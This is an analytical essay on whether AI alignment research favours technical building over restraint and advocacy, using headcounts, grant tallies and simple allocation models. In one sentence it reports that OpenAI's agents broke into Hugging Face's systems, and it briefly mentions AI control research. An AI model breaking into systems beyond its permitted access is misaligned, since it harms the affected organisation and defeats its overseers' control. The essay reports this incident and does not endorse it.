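# The preference for building in AI alignment research: is it a bias, and can funders correct it?

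## What the charge of builder bias says

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people intend. Technical alignment researchers look for ways to solve it and to check whether a given system does what its makers wanted. Many people entered the field because they feared that AI systems more capable than humans would pursue aims of their own and that nobody would be able to stop them. If that fear is sound, research is only one possible response. People could also slow AI development, limit it by law, or decline to build the dangerous systems at all.

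Some critics, several of them inside the field, say that people who work on alignment like to build things, and that this preference steers the field toward technical fixes and away from slowing AI down, campaigning and other non-technical work. The charge rests on the hypothesis that alignment researchers see themselves as builders of systems and choose their work accordingly. This hypothesis is unproven, and much of the evidence people offer for it concerns something else.

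### The kinds of work, and who pays for them

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes several branches of technical research. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its intermediate computations. Evaluators test what a model could do if misused, for instance whether it will give instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. In one such scheme, debate, a model defends its answer against a challenger, often a copy of itself, and a human who could not have checked the answer without help judges who won. Most of this research is a constructive agenda, meaning that it produces a system, method or tool rather than a limit on what others build.

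Governance researchers study the rules and institutions that could manage AI. Advocates try to persuade lawmakers, companies or the public to act, by lobbying, campaigning and media work. Field-builders recruit, train and organise people for any of these jobs. Restraint, which means slowing, pausing, limiting or not building some AI systems, is a goal that people in different occupations can share. One person can study it, another can lobby for it, and a third can engineer the equipment that would make it enforceable.

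How AI safety is defined affects the argument about bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count a research project as AI safety whenever it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which includes work on discrimination and privacy that the field often treats as marginal. This definition is broad, but it covers only research projects. It excludes lobbying campaigns, however much harm they might prevent, so anyone who uses it to count AI safety work will find hardly any advocacy.

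Much of the charitable money comes from a few sources. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The technology news site TNW reported in 2026 that Coefficient had directed about $7 billion across all its causes since 2014, nearly all of it from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grants platform Manifund estimated that Coefficient gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected it to give about $1 billion in 2026. Over the same two years, it expected Longview Philanthropy's giving to rise from $60 million to $200 million and the OpenAI Foundation's from nothing to $250 million. Manifund's figures also appeared as the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Their compiler warns that many are best guesses and that some money may be counted twice, once when a large funder gives it and again when a smaller one passes it on.

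AI companies also fund their own safety teams, and their founders and staff are becoming donors who could give far more than the older foundations. TNW cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets.

A tally of charitable grants will miss political spending. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that political action committees favouring AI regulation became a major funding force in the 2026 American midterm campaign. One, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Another, Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave a further $3 million to a group supporting a Californian candidate with a long record on AI safety.

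### Grace's double standard

In December 2022, when there was far less of this political activity, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published the clearest early statement of the charge, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace (2022) opens with a caricature of conversations she had been hearing for years. Some people propose to design a godlike, perfectly good AI before someone else builds a murderous one. When others remark that this sounds ambitious, they reply that it matters a lot and that they are extremely smart. They work on it for fifteen years and give up. Someone then asks whether they might try to stop people from building the dangerous AI. They balk, saying that this would mean coordinating a great many people and that they are not delusional.

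She objected to "such different standards of ambition". In her view, people put enormous effort into technical alignment despite its enormous difficulty, but stopped discussing how to slow AI down when that looked perhaps as hard. If they had approached technical work the same way, she wrote, there would be no AI safety community, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

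She used "slowing down" broadly, to include a general drop in the pace of AI research, a shift of effort from riskier to safer projects, and a halt to whole categories of work until somebody could show them to be safe. The means she listed included persuading researchers and funders to stop pushing AI forward, writing precautions for laboratories to adopt in advance, restricting the supply of computing power, and changing how journals publish risky results. She thought people skipped over these dull measures because the phrase made them think of sabotage or an impossibly perfect world agreement.

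The obstacle people raised most readily was a race that careless developers win if careful ones slow down. Grace answered with a toy game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. If nothing else can go wrong, building is always the better move. The game changes if any building, by one player or both, has a probability *p* of destroying everything, in which case each player loses ten units. Building alone is then worth 9 − 20*p*, against 0 if both hold back, so a player who expects the other to hold back should do the same once *p* passes 0.45. A player who expects the other to build gets −1 − 10*p* by building and −10 by holding back, so building is better until *p* reaches 0.9. Grace worked through the case of *p* = 0.5, in which each player does best to copy the other.

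The numbers are invented, as she said. Still, for a wide middle range of *p*, the right move depends on what each side expects of the other, and diplomacy and persuasion can change those expectations. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone cannot cite the race as a reason to build. But the game does not show that restraint would work, because a real opponent may believe that *p* is small and build regardless of what the first player does.

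Grace said she had "a one-person window" into a large community, and thought that conversations in Washington, or elsewhere in Berkeley, might have gone differently. She granted that people already avoided speeding AI up, and that some discussed versions of slowing it down under other names. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow it down. Her first guess was "probably", but she mainly wanted people to think about it. Her evidence is testimony about conversations, and it bears on how people reasoned. She also listed possible private motives, but as impressions and guesses.

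### The technological fix

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government centre for nuclear research, gave a respectable reason for holding social and technical difficulties to different standards. He coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to the historian Johnston (2018) in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that a social problem exists because many people individually behave badly, so solving it means persuading many people. Solving a technological problem takes far fewer decisions. Once Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, for example, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. Weinberg therefore preferred building safer cars to teaching everyone to drive carefully, and taking fresh water from the sea to asking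 Californians to use less. He even proposed the hydrogen bomb as the nearest thing to a fix for war. Yet he conceded that such fixes are incomplete and tend to replace one social problem with another, and that technology "will never replace social engineering". He thought it could buy time for slow social change.

Weinberg acknowledged that the tools people have can influence which problems they take up. He doubted that Americans would have worried nearly as much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not offered a neat solution. He also ended by urging the government to use its laboratories on social problems, partly because it already had them. Critics of the alignment field suspect that its choice of problems is influenced in a similar way. But advocates of restraint in AI reverse the roles Weinberg gave to technical and social measures. They want a social measure, a slowdown,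 to provide time for technical researchers, among others, to use.

### What changed after 2022

Grace's dialogue describes its own period, and the best-known change since then was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. MIRI first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that he had been wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It began an engineering-heavy research push in 2017, which its leaders judged by the end of 2020 to have largely failed. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had proved more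 receptive after the release of ChatGPT than they expected. They still thought policy "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to do so than any other plan they knew of.

That spring MIRI said its communications work aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It left protests and grassroots organising to others because they did not suit its strengths. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) reported a communications team of about seven, a governance team that had helped draft a treaty, and a small amount of remaining alignment research.

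This history partly supports the critics. MIRI admitted in its 2024 update that until recently it had placed much more hope in a technical route, despite how little progress anyone had made, which is very close to what Grace had described. But the same people gave up that route once they judged that it had failed, which should have been hard if they had a fixed identity as builders. One staff member dissented in a note to the update, arguing that MIRI's comparative advantage was in research, which is a reason based on skill and doesn't depend on a preference for building.

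In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It is curious that their first request is for someone to develop tools. Signing is easy, and the signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but they build AI for a living and want the means to slow it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that by early December Amodei had published a second essay on pacing AI, with a five-part plan for legislation.

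### Four contrasts

The charge usually conflates four contrasts: technical versus non-technical work, building versus restraining, research versus advocacy, and easy versus hard problems. Evidence about one does not settle the others.

Technical work can serve restraint as well as building, so the fact that most of a funder's grants are technical does not by itself show a preference for building. For example, MIRI's governance team is asking what it would take to verify how the owners of AI chips use them, in a way that nobody can tamper with. This is largely an engineering problem, and solving it would help governments enforce a halt.

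Likewise, a person who prefers restraint may want to study it or to campaign for it. The same team has written a draft international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. MIRI's budget puts most governance work under research, with a projected $2.3 million for 2026, and communications under outreach, with $3.2 million. A funder could pay for the draft but refuse to pay anyone to lobby senators for it. That funder would have a bias toward research, perhaps a harmful one, but not a bias toward building.

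Advocacy can support or oppose restraint in AI development, so more spending on advocacy does not necessarily mean more spending on restraint. Leading the Future, a political committee that started in 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, does only advocacy, and Hashim describes its purpose as discouraging AI regulation.

The dispute over easy and hard problems lies mostly within technical research. MIRI complained in its 2024 update that the field had mostly worked on topics other than the core difficulties of alignment, or had assumed those difficulties away. If so, researchers are showing a streetlight effect, working where progress is easy to see instead of where the problem lies. The remedy would be technical research on harder problems, so the field could remain as technical as it is now.

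The word "builder" is hard to apply outside technical research. A governance researcher who spends a year studying how inspectors might monitor data centres produces a report, and it would be odd to say she builds systems. The founder of an advocacy group does build a staff, a donor list and a coalition. But if that counts as building, advocates are builders too, and a preference for building cannot explain why there are so few of them. The hypothesis can explain the shortage only if "building" means making technical systems, methods or tools.

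### The chain of causes

In that narrower sense, the charge consists of three claims: people's identity shapes what they choose to work on, their choices shape how the field divides its people and money, and the resulting division is worse than some available alternative. The charge holds only if all three are true. If each has a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all three are true is about one in three.

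To test whether identity shapes choice, one would compare people with similar skills and beliefs about AI risk who face similar pay and job security. The claim fails if those who think of themselves as makers take technical posts no more often than the others. The comparison has to account for skill because a good engineer has reason to do engineering even without a special love of it. Grace's double standard is weak evidence here, because it could also arise in people with no taste for building. They may have spent far longer thinking about one kind of difficulty than the other.

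Even strong personal tastes might not affect the field's allocation. Employers and grantmakers decide how many jobs exist, and if advocacy groups turn away qualified applicants for lack of money, then researchers' tastes are not what keeps advocacy small. A selection effect could also shape the allocation without anyone preferring the outcome, if projects with visible results survive and the rest close. An allocation that follows money and vacancies, and does not change when applicants' preferences do, would refute the claim.

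The last claim is about marginal value, the good done by the next person or dollar rather than the average one. A field that spends nine-tenths of its money on technical work may be spending it well. The claim is false if the next dollar spent on technical work does at least as much good as it would in any available alternative. An alternative is available only if there are competent people to do the work and a lawful way to pay them. MIRI, for example, notes that its charitable status under American tax law limits the policy work it can do.

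A funder who accepts only this last claim already has reason to move money, whatever the researchers' motives were. But the remedy depends on why people stay out of advocacy. Paying for new positions is enough if the reason is a lack of money, but if people prefer building, the positions will stay unfilled until someone recruits different people.

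## Counting people and money against a stated standard

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in September 2025 and about 500 on non-technical AI safety (policy, governance, advocacy and similar work). His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The non-technical share therefore appears to have risen from a quarter to 45% in three years, and anyone who thinks a preference for building governs the field has to explain that rise.

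McAleese's estimates are rough. He listed the organisations he could find, partly by using an AI search tool, and then visited their websites himself. He put each organisation into a category and judged its size from its team page, its staff's LinkedIn profiles and its published work. He called the result "an intuitive guess". His published tables list 604 FTEs at 67 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 non-technical ones, 1,093 in total.

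Readers told McAleese that his count was too high in some places and too low in others. He had entered Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, and correcting this lowered his count of active technical staff from 620 to 604. A staff member at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 FTEs he had listed there worked on the relevant risks. Others thought he had counted too few people. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with his figure of 30. Another, who works on technical safety at a university, pointed out that a lot of this work happens at places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. McAleese agreed that he was counting staff at safety organisations and using them as a proxy for the field. Another reader noticed that he had revised his figures for past years upward, and inferred that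 the true number of technical researchers in 2025 might be 50 to 100% higher than his estimate.

The growth since 2022 is harder to trust than the 2025 totals. McAleese's tables list founding dates, and 361 of his 604 technical FTEs work at organisations founded by 2022, not far above the 300 he counted at the time. The equivalent figure for non-technical FTEs is 294 of 489, but he counted only 100 at the time. Either the older non-technical groups tripled in size or he missed many of them the first time. He probably missed many, so the non-technical side has grown, but by less than the nearly fivefold increase in his totals. Much of the real growth is in government. The European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart account for 85 of the 195 FTEs at non-technical bodies founded since 2022.

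### Who counts as an advocate

Many of the 489 people counted as "non-technical" do work that doesn't involve persuasion. By McAleese's labels, 223 work in governance, 161 in research, 20 in forecasting and 6 in whistleblower support or as watchdogs. The remaining 79, or 7% of the whole field, work at groups he labels advocacy. The groups that campaign mainly for restraint have 35 FTEs in his table, or 3% of the field, with 20 at PauseAI, 10 at ControlAI and 5 at MIRI. Together they are smaller than the European AI Office, which has 50.

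McAleese gave each organisation a single label, and several could have received a different one. The Future Society (18 FTEs) does a good deal of policy research, and the AI Futures Project (5 FTEs) is best known for a forecast. Conversely, he labelled AI Now, Encode and the AI Policy Institute as governance, although all three publicly push for particular policies. The list of restraint groups above excludes the Future of Life Institute because it does many things, but it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

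| Who is in the numerator | FTEs | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that McAleese labels advocacy | 79 | 1,093 | 7.2% |
| The same, minus The Future Society and the AI Futures Project | 56 | 1,093 | 5.1% |
| The same 79, plus AI Now, Encode, the AI Policy Institute and the whistleblower and watchdog groups | 108 | 1,093 | 9.9% |
| The same 79, with the British, European and American government bodies out of the total | 79 | 958 | 8.2% |
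| The same 79, as a share of non-technical staff | 79 | 489 | 16.2% |
| PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI | 35 | 1,093 | 3.2% |
| The same three, plus the Future of Life Institute | 45 | 1,093 | 4.1% |

So relabelling a few organisations can raise the advocacy share by a little over a third or cut it by almost a third, but it doesn't raise it above a tenth of the field. If McAleese undercounted technical staff, the share is lower. If there are twice as many technical researchers as he found, and he missed nobody else, the 79 advocates are under 5% of the field.

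The technical share is 55% on McAleese's figures, which is less lopsided than the small advocacy share might suggest. It rises to 59% if one leaves out the three government bodies and counts the Leverhulme Centre at a quarter of its size. It falls to 53% if one counts MATS (a training programme for researchers) and the London Initiative for AI Safety as field-building, and therefore non-technical. Strikingly few people in his table do advocacy. Most of the others on the non-technical side study policy or work for a regulator, and a preference for building technical systems can't explain that choice.

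Not all the technical staff build. McAleese puts 100 of them under evaluations, at METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. A bad test result can be a reason to hold a model back. He puts another 10, at Redwood Research, under AI control, which means methods for preventing a model from doing damage even if the model is misaligned. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Any tally would include that grant as technical funding, although it helped pay for an investigation of another organization's system.

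### Researchers and advocates in American governance

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Jason Green-Lowe (2025) counted a narrower group and drew a stronger conclusion. He worked at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that briefed congressional offices. Among people working on American AI governance, he found 202.5 full-time equivalents studying policy and 55.75 trying to get it adopted, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

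He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn to sort people by job title. He put researchers, fellows and policy analysts in one group, and government relations staff, communications directors and engagement specialists in the other. He split managers and support staff according to what their organisation did, and counted some people as half-time because they seemed to have other work. He left out technical researchers, field-builders, most professors and students, and all government employees, who are not supposed to push for particular policies. He also left out anyone who thinks companies should decide everything for themselves.

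Green-Lowe described many of these decisions as snap judgements, but thought the true ratio was between 3 and 4. He omitted the ten people at his own group because he expected them to lose their jobs soon. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the original ratio to 3.1. He also omitted the 22 staff of Epoch AI because they mostly forecast trends in AI. Counting only them, as researchers, would raise the original ratio to 4.0. In considering the objection that researchers do some advocacy themselves, he supposed that each of 200 researchers spends a tenth of the week on it and is half as effective as a professional. This gave him roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates, which is still nearly 3 to 1.

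Green-Lowe did not publish his list, though he offered to show it to people he trusted. Some of the organisations on it prefer to pass for ordinary think tanks, and he thought naming them would distract from his argument. He also had a stake in the answer, because most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund his group and he was asking readers for money. McAleese's public table offers a partial check. It lists 404 FTEs in governance, research and forecasting and 79 in advocacy, a ratio of 5.1 to 1. Without the three government bodies, which Green-Lowe would also have excluded, the ratio is 4.0. The two men covered different countries, and one sorted by job title while the other sorted by organisation, so the closeness of their results may be partly luck. Still, it would be surprising if advocates outnumbered governance researchers.

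Everyone in Green-Lowe's count is non-technical. His ratio is good evidence of a tilt toward research and no evidence at all about builders.

### Grants since 2005

Money is harder to sort than people. The most ambitious attempt is a genealogy of AI safety published in July 2026. Its compiler logged 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as foundings, papers and grants, and sorted them into 18 directions of research and related work. Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the events up to 2013 to 6% of those since 2024, while technical safety rose to about 60%. Governance was still the largest single direction in the latest period, with 26 of the 82 events that did not involve money.

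The compiler warns that these shares reflect how hard one person looked for events rather than the field's priorities. The compiler searched recent years in much more detail than early ones, which is one reason 2024 has the most events. A summit and a three-person startup also count equally, as one event each. The compiler recommends money and publications as better guides to real activity.

The 79 itemised funding entries total about $764 million, with about $128 million in 2014–2019, $59 million in 2020–2021, $242 million in 2022–2023 and $335 million from 2024 on. Governments supplied 44% of the total, nearly all of it since 2023. The largest government source was the UK's AI Security Institute and its predecessor, at $159 million. Some of the government entries are announced budgets that agencies may not have spent. The compiler kept $268 million of venture capital for safety startups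 separate because investors expect it back.

When the same money is sorted by kind of work, field-building accounts for $326 million (43% of the total), evaluations for $97 million, and interpretability for $1 million. The compiler grouped the directions into four broad families: foundations, technical safety, capabilities, and governance with infrastructure. Advocacy is not one of them, so this dataset cannot show whether funders neglect it.

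The largest category, field-building, also mixes different kinds of work. It includes the £100 million taskforce that became the UK's AI Security Institute, and much of that institute's work is testing models. Moving that one entry, about $125 million, to evaluations would reduce field-building to about $201 million and raise evaluations to about $222 million, making a technical category the largest.

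In the compiler's series, governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $1.5 million in 2020 and $18.4 million in 2023, which the compiler calls a 46-fold increase. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023. But the quoted series skips 2019, when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) committed $55 million over five years to found a policy research centre at Georgetown University. That grant is larger than the amounts quoted for 2018 and 2020 through 2023 combined. Governance funding did grow quickly after ChatGPT, but funders should not give the 46-fold figure much weight.

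The compiler also compared grants with papers. The number of interpretability preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, and relative to its grants the topic had about 37 times as many papers as the average for the field. Governance, scalable oversight and the mathematical theory of agents had fewer papers relative to their grants than average. McAleese's table suggests that interpretability researchers are paid largely from sources other than these grants. He lists 122 FTEs at organisations he labels interpretability, and $1 million in grants spread over all of them is about $8,500 each. Forty of the 122 work at Anthropic, and 29 at Goodfire, a startup that raised $50 million from investors. A successful governance project may produce a briefing or a clause in a bill, which a search for preprints would miss.

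Older estimates of the field's funding are no more reliable. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, estimated in 2017 that global spending on AI safety was about $9 million a year. According to the genealogy, Open Philanthropy alone gave $43 million to technical safety that year, including $30 million in general support for OpenAI. The total differs severalfold depending on whether a grant to a company that builds AI counts as safety funding.

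### Money in 2026, and money that nobody tallies

The genealogy also misses most of the largest funder's current giving. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The genealogy's itemised grants from the foundation total $177 million over its whole history. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* put the foundation's expected giving to all causes in 2026 at $2 billion, so about half would go to AI safety.

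The category "technical AI safety, security and field-building" does not separate the three, and it does not mention policy or advocacy. Manifund estimated that Coefficient gave $409 million to AI safety of every kind in 2025. If that estimate and the category's total are both right and cover the same grants, $58 million, or 14%, went to work outside the category. This remainder is uncertain because Manifund's figure is partly guesswork and Manifund and Coefficient may define AI safety differently. A critic could reasonably ask Coefficient for the actual number.

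Both headcounts date from 2025, before this increase. If the new money goes to technical teams in the proportions its heading suggests, the field will look more technical in 2027 than it did when McAleese described it, regardless of anyone's preferences. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants drawn from public sources, should make it easier to follow the shift as it happens.

Public grant records leave out two large sums, and the omissions skew a tally in opposite directions. The first is political spending. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported a surge in this spending three weeks before the American midterm elections. Hashim and Irwin wrote that same week that Leading the Future, the big committee opposed to AI regulation, had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while its pro-safety rivals were growing. Charities may not give to candidates,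 so donors who want to do so use a separate vehicle, and a tally of charitable grants overstates the technical share of their giving.

The other omission is what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. McAleese counts 90 technical FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and told a reader that he might be underestimating the first two. Assuming $1 million a year per person for pay and computing, 90 people would cost $90 million a year. OpenAI also once promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman systems, but the genealogy leaves this out of the totals because the promise had no dollar figure. Adding company spending would make the field look more technical, probably by a lot. It is less clear whether philanthropists should count this spending, since they cannot redirect it.

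### From a ratio to a judgement

A ratio of 3.6 to 1 is not evidence of bias without a standard for what the ratio should be. Suppose each kind of work adds *v* log *x* to a field's total value, where *x* is the number of people doing the work and *v* is a weight for how much it matters. The logarithm represents diminishing returns, so going from 10 people to 20 adds as much as going from 100 to 200. The next person then adds about *v*/*x*. If *v*/*x* is higher in advocacy than in research, moving someone from research to advocacy raises the total. The total is highest when *v*/*x* is the same for both, which means the numbers of people are proportional to the weights.

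Two people who accept every number in Green-Lowe's count can therefore disagree about whether the field is balanced. His ratio of 3.6 to 1 is exactly right if research deserves 3.6 times the weight of advocacy. If the two deserve equal weight, the next advocate is worth 3.6 times as much as the next researcher, and the field is badly out of balance.

Returns may also diminish faster or slower than the logarithm implies. A more general rule is that the next person adds *v*/*x*ᵉ. At *e* = 0 the hundredth person is as useful as the first, and *e* = 1 is the logarithmic case. At the best split, the ratio of the weights equals the ratio of people raised to the power *e*. The ratio of the weights is how many times as much the next researcher would be worth as the next advocate if there were equal numbers of each.

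| Ratio of people | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance researchers to advocates, 3.6 to 1 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 13 |
| Technical staff to all advocates, 7.6 to 1 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 58 |
| Technical staff to restraint campaigners, 17 to 1 | 4.2 | 17 | about 300 |

Each entry is the value ratio a person must accept to think the present split is right. If returns diminish slowly, someone can defend all three splits with fairly ordinary opinions. If they diminish fast, a defender of the last split has to believe that a technical researcher would be worth 300 campaigners if there were equal numbers of each. That belief would be strange, so in that case the ratio is evidence against the field's present split. None of the people who made these counts tried to estimate *e*.

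A funder can still use the formula, provided they set the weights before looking at the current portfolio. Weights chosen afterwards will probably justify whatever the portfolio already contains. Suppose a funder decides that technical work deserves three times the weight of campaigning for restraint. With logarithmic returns, the right split is 3 to 1, and at the present 17 to 1 the next campaigner is worth almost six times as much as the next technical researcher. An error of a few dozen people in McAleese's table won't reverse that. At *e* = 0.5, the next campaigner is worth only about 1.4 times as much, or 1.2 times if the Future of Life Institute counts as a restraint group. When the difference is that small, the funder should spend the effort on finding out how good the particular applicants are.

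The formula applies to the whole field, so a single funder's portfolio need not match it. For example, a funder might give governance research and advocacy equal weight and have enough money for 50 new posts. Since there are already 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates, all 50 should be advocates, and researchers would still outnumber advocates by almost two to one. The funder's portfolio would be 100% advocacy and still unbiased. Similarly, a foundation that funds only technical research might be filling a gap that others left, although given the field's current makeup, its staff would have to give technical work a very high weight to justify that claim.

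People also differ in cost. If a good lobbyist costs twice as much as a policy researcher, funders should compare what the next dollar buys in each role, and the best number of lobbyists is lower than if the two cost the same. Counting people can therefore lead to a different conclusion about the same portfolio than counting dollars.

### Core staff and support staff

Green-Lowe thinks he can work out the right ratio of researchers to advocates without asking anyone for weights. In his view, research helps only by making advocates more effective, and a team that supports another should almost always be the smaller of the two. A builder with a thousand workers and 300 acres should make one worker a full-time surveyor, but a builder with a single workmate would be foolish to do so, because a surveyor's value depends on how many carpenters he helps, and only one would be left.

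He extends this to several layers. Legislators and regulators who change AI developers' incentives are at level 0. Advocates who persuade them are at level 1, and people who draft bills for the advocates are at level 2. Commentary on proposals is at level 3, and general theorising is at level 4. He would put most of the governance community at level 1 and perhaps 10 or 20% at level 2. He thinks most published research is at level 3 or 4. With fewer than 60 advocates in the country, he doubts that anyone should be writing commentary full time.

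To formalize the surveyor argument, let *A* be the number of advocates and *R* the number of researchers, and suppose each researcher raises every advocate's output by a fraction *b*. Total output is then *A*(1 + *bR*). If the two groups together have *N* people, replacing *R* with *N* − *A* and setting the derivative to zero gives *A* = *N*/2 + 1/(2*b*). Advocates should therefore be at least half of the staff, however useful the researchers are. If *b* is below 1/*N*, there should be no researchers.

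With Green-Lowe's numbers, *N* is about 258. If each researcher makes every advocate 1% more effective, the best split is 179 advocates and 79 researchers, which produces 1.9 times as much as the present split. If research is far more helpful than that, the best split approaches 129 of each, which still produces about 1.5 times as much. So on this formula the present ratio is wrong for every value of *b*, and Green-Lowe's conclusion follows.

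This result depends heavily on the formula, though. Suppose instead that output is *A*<sup>*p*</sup>*R*<sup>*q*</sup>, so that 1% more advocates raises output by about *p*% and 1% more researchers raises it by about *q*%. The best ratio of advocates to researchers is then *p* to *q*, so researchers should outnumber advocates whenever *q* is larger than *p*. The present ratio is ideal if *q* = 3.6*p*. In the surveyor formula, 1% more advocates always raises output by 1%, while 1% more researchers always raises it by less, so the rule that support staff should be in the minority is built into the formula.

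Many organisations break the rule. An air force has more mechanics than pilots, and a member of Congress, who is at level 0 in Green-Lowe's own scheme, employs many aides to prepare one vote. In both cases, adding a person to the core job would achieve little without a lot of preparation to support them. The case for more advocates depends on how quickly extra ones stop being useful, and Green-Lowe has some direct evidence on this. In December 2024 he met staff from at least five congressional offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The following February, a member of Congress did not know that humans cannot simply read off what a language model is doing. When offices lack information this basic, a sixtieth advocate would probably still tell them something new. This is a better argument for more advocates than the surveyor example,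 but it comes from one advocate's diary, and a funder would want to hear from the offices.

Research also stays useful longer than advocacy does. A policy paper from last year can help this year's advocates, but last year's meetings have to be repeated after an election. If the stock of earlier work is worth the output of *S* current researchers, the surveyor formula gives *A* = *N*/2 + *S*/2 + 1/(2*b*), so the more usable research already exists, the more of today's staff should be advocates. Green-Lowe believes there is already plenty, and devotes one post of his series to policy ideas that nobody has drafted or taken to lawmakers. But AI changes fast enough to make much of the old policy work obsolete, and researchers are needed to replace it.

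His argument also assumes which work is core. He starts from the goal of changing AI developers' incentives, which makes advocates the core staff and researchers their support. Someone who expects the problem to have a technical solution would start from the goal of a working alignment method. Technical researchers would then be the core staff, and advocates who win them time would be support. By the same staffing rule, the field should then have more technical researchers than advocates.

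## Testing whether a taste for building drives people's choices

The headcounts show where people work but not why they chose to work there. The first claim in the charge is that seeing themselves as makers influences researchers' choices. The evidence for this claim comes from reported conversations, experiments on how people solve puzzles, studies of engineering students, and a few surveys of alignment researchers.

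### Motives reported from conversation

After listing the respectable arguments against slowing AI down, Grace added some motives that she called "less endorsable or less altruistic or more silly". Some people hope that advanced AI will give them very long lives, and a delay that would hardly matter to later generations could mean that they die just before the benefits arrive. Others are grateful for what technology has done for humanity and find it painful to side, even superficially, with the Luddites. Some feel that working out how minds work, well enough to make new ones out of mathematics, is so deep a project that it must be right to take part. Others dislike conflict, and campaigning for slower AI means getting in the way of somebody else's project, which feels hostile and seems to need a better justification than pursuing one's own.

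Grace had heard each of these motives at least once or thought she saw it at work in other people. She did not count how many people mentioned each one, or check whether those people had chosen different jobs from everyone else. The list is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but not evidence of how common or strong the motives are. Her impression was also that people moved toward her views when she argued with them. That is some evidence against a deep-seated preference, since people attached to an identity are usually harder to persuade, though friends may agree out of politeness.

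Only the attraction of making minds is a taste for building, and the other motives would affect people's choices differently. Someone who hates obstructing others might refuse to campaign against an AI company but happily lobby for a bigger government safety budget. Someone who hopes to live to see the benefits has a reason to oppose a slowdown whatever their job, and it should be stronger at 60 than at 25. Someone who fears looking like a Luddite might be satisfied by Grace's reply that refusing radioactive toothpaste doesn't make a person an enemy of technology. People outside engineering will often share these three motives, so if the motives are what keeps advocacy small, recruiting from outside engineering won't help much.

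Grace also inferred a motive from the way people argued. Suppose a friend says he would like to go to the beach, but he is expecting a package, it might be windy, and his jacket needs washing. When somebody solves these problems, he says it will soon be time for dinner. He may not want to go. People discussing a slowdown seemed similar to Grace, which she found strange given their enthusiasm for hard technical problems. But a person with five sound objections would also move on to the second after losing the first. To distinguish reluctance from sincere objections, a researcher would have to ask people beforehand what would change their minds, then see whether it did.

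### Forgetting to take things away

Psychologists have studied a more general tendency that might explain the neglect of restraint. In 2021 Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse, Andrew Hales and Leidy Klotz published experiments in *Nature* on whether people trying to improve something think of taking parts away. Klotz describes one of them in *Subtract*, Behavioral Scientist's extract from his book. Each participant received a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block, and had to make it strong enough to hold a masonry brick above a toy figure. Participants earned a dollar if they succeeded and paid ten cents for each piece they added. The best solution was to remove the single block, so that the roof sat firmly on the layer below.

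Of the 98 people who received only these instructions, 41% removed the block. The experimenters told another 99 people that removing pieces was free, and 61% of them removed it. Adams explained in the University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving, New UVA Study Finds That Less Is More* that both groups already knew removal was free when the experimenters quizzed them. The reminder therefore brought to mind an option they had overlooked rather than giving them new information.

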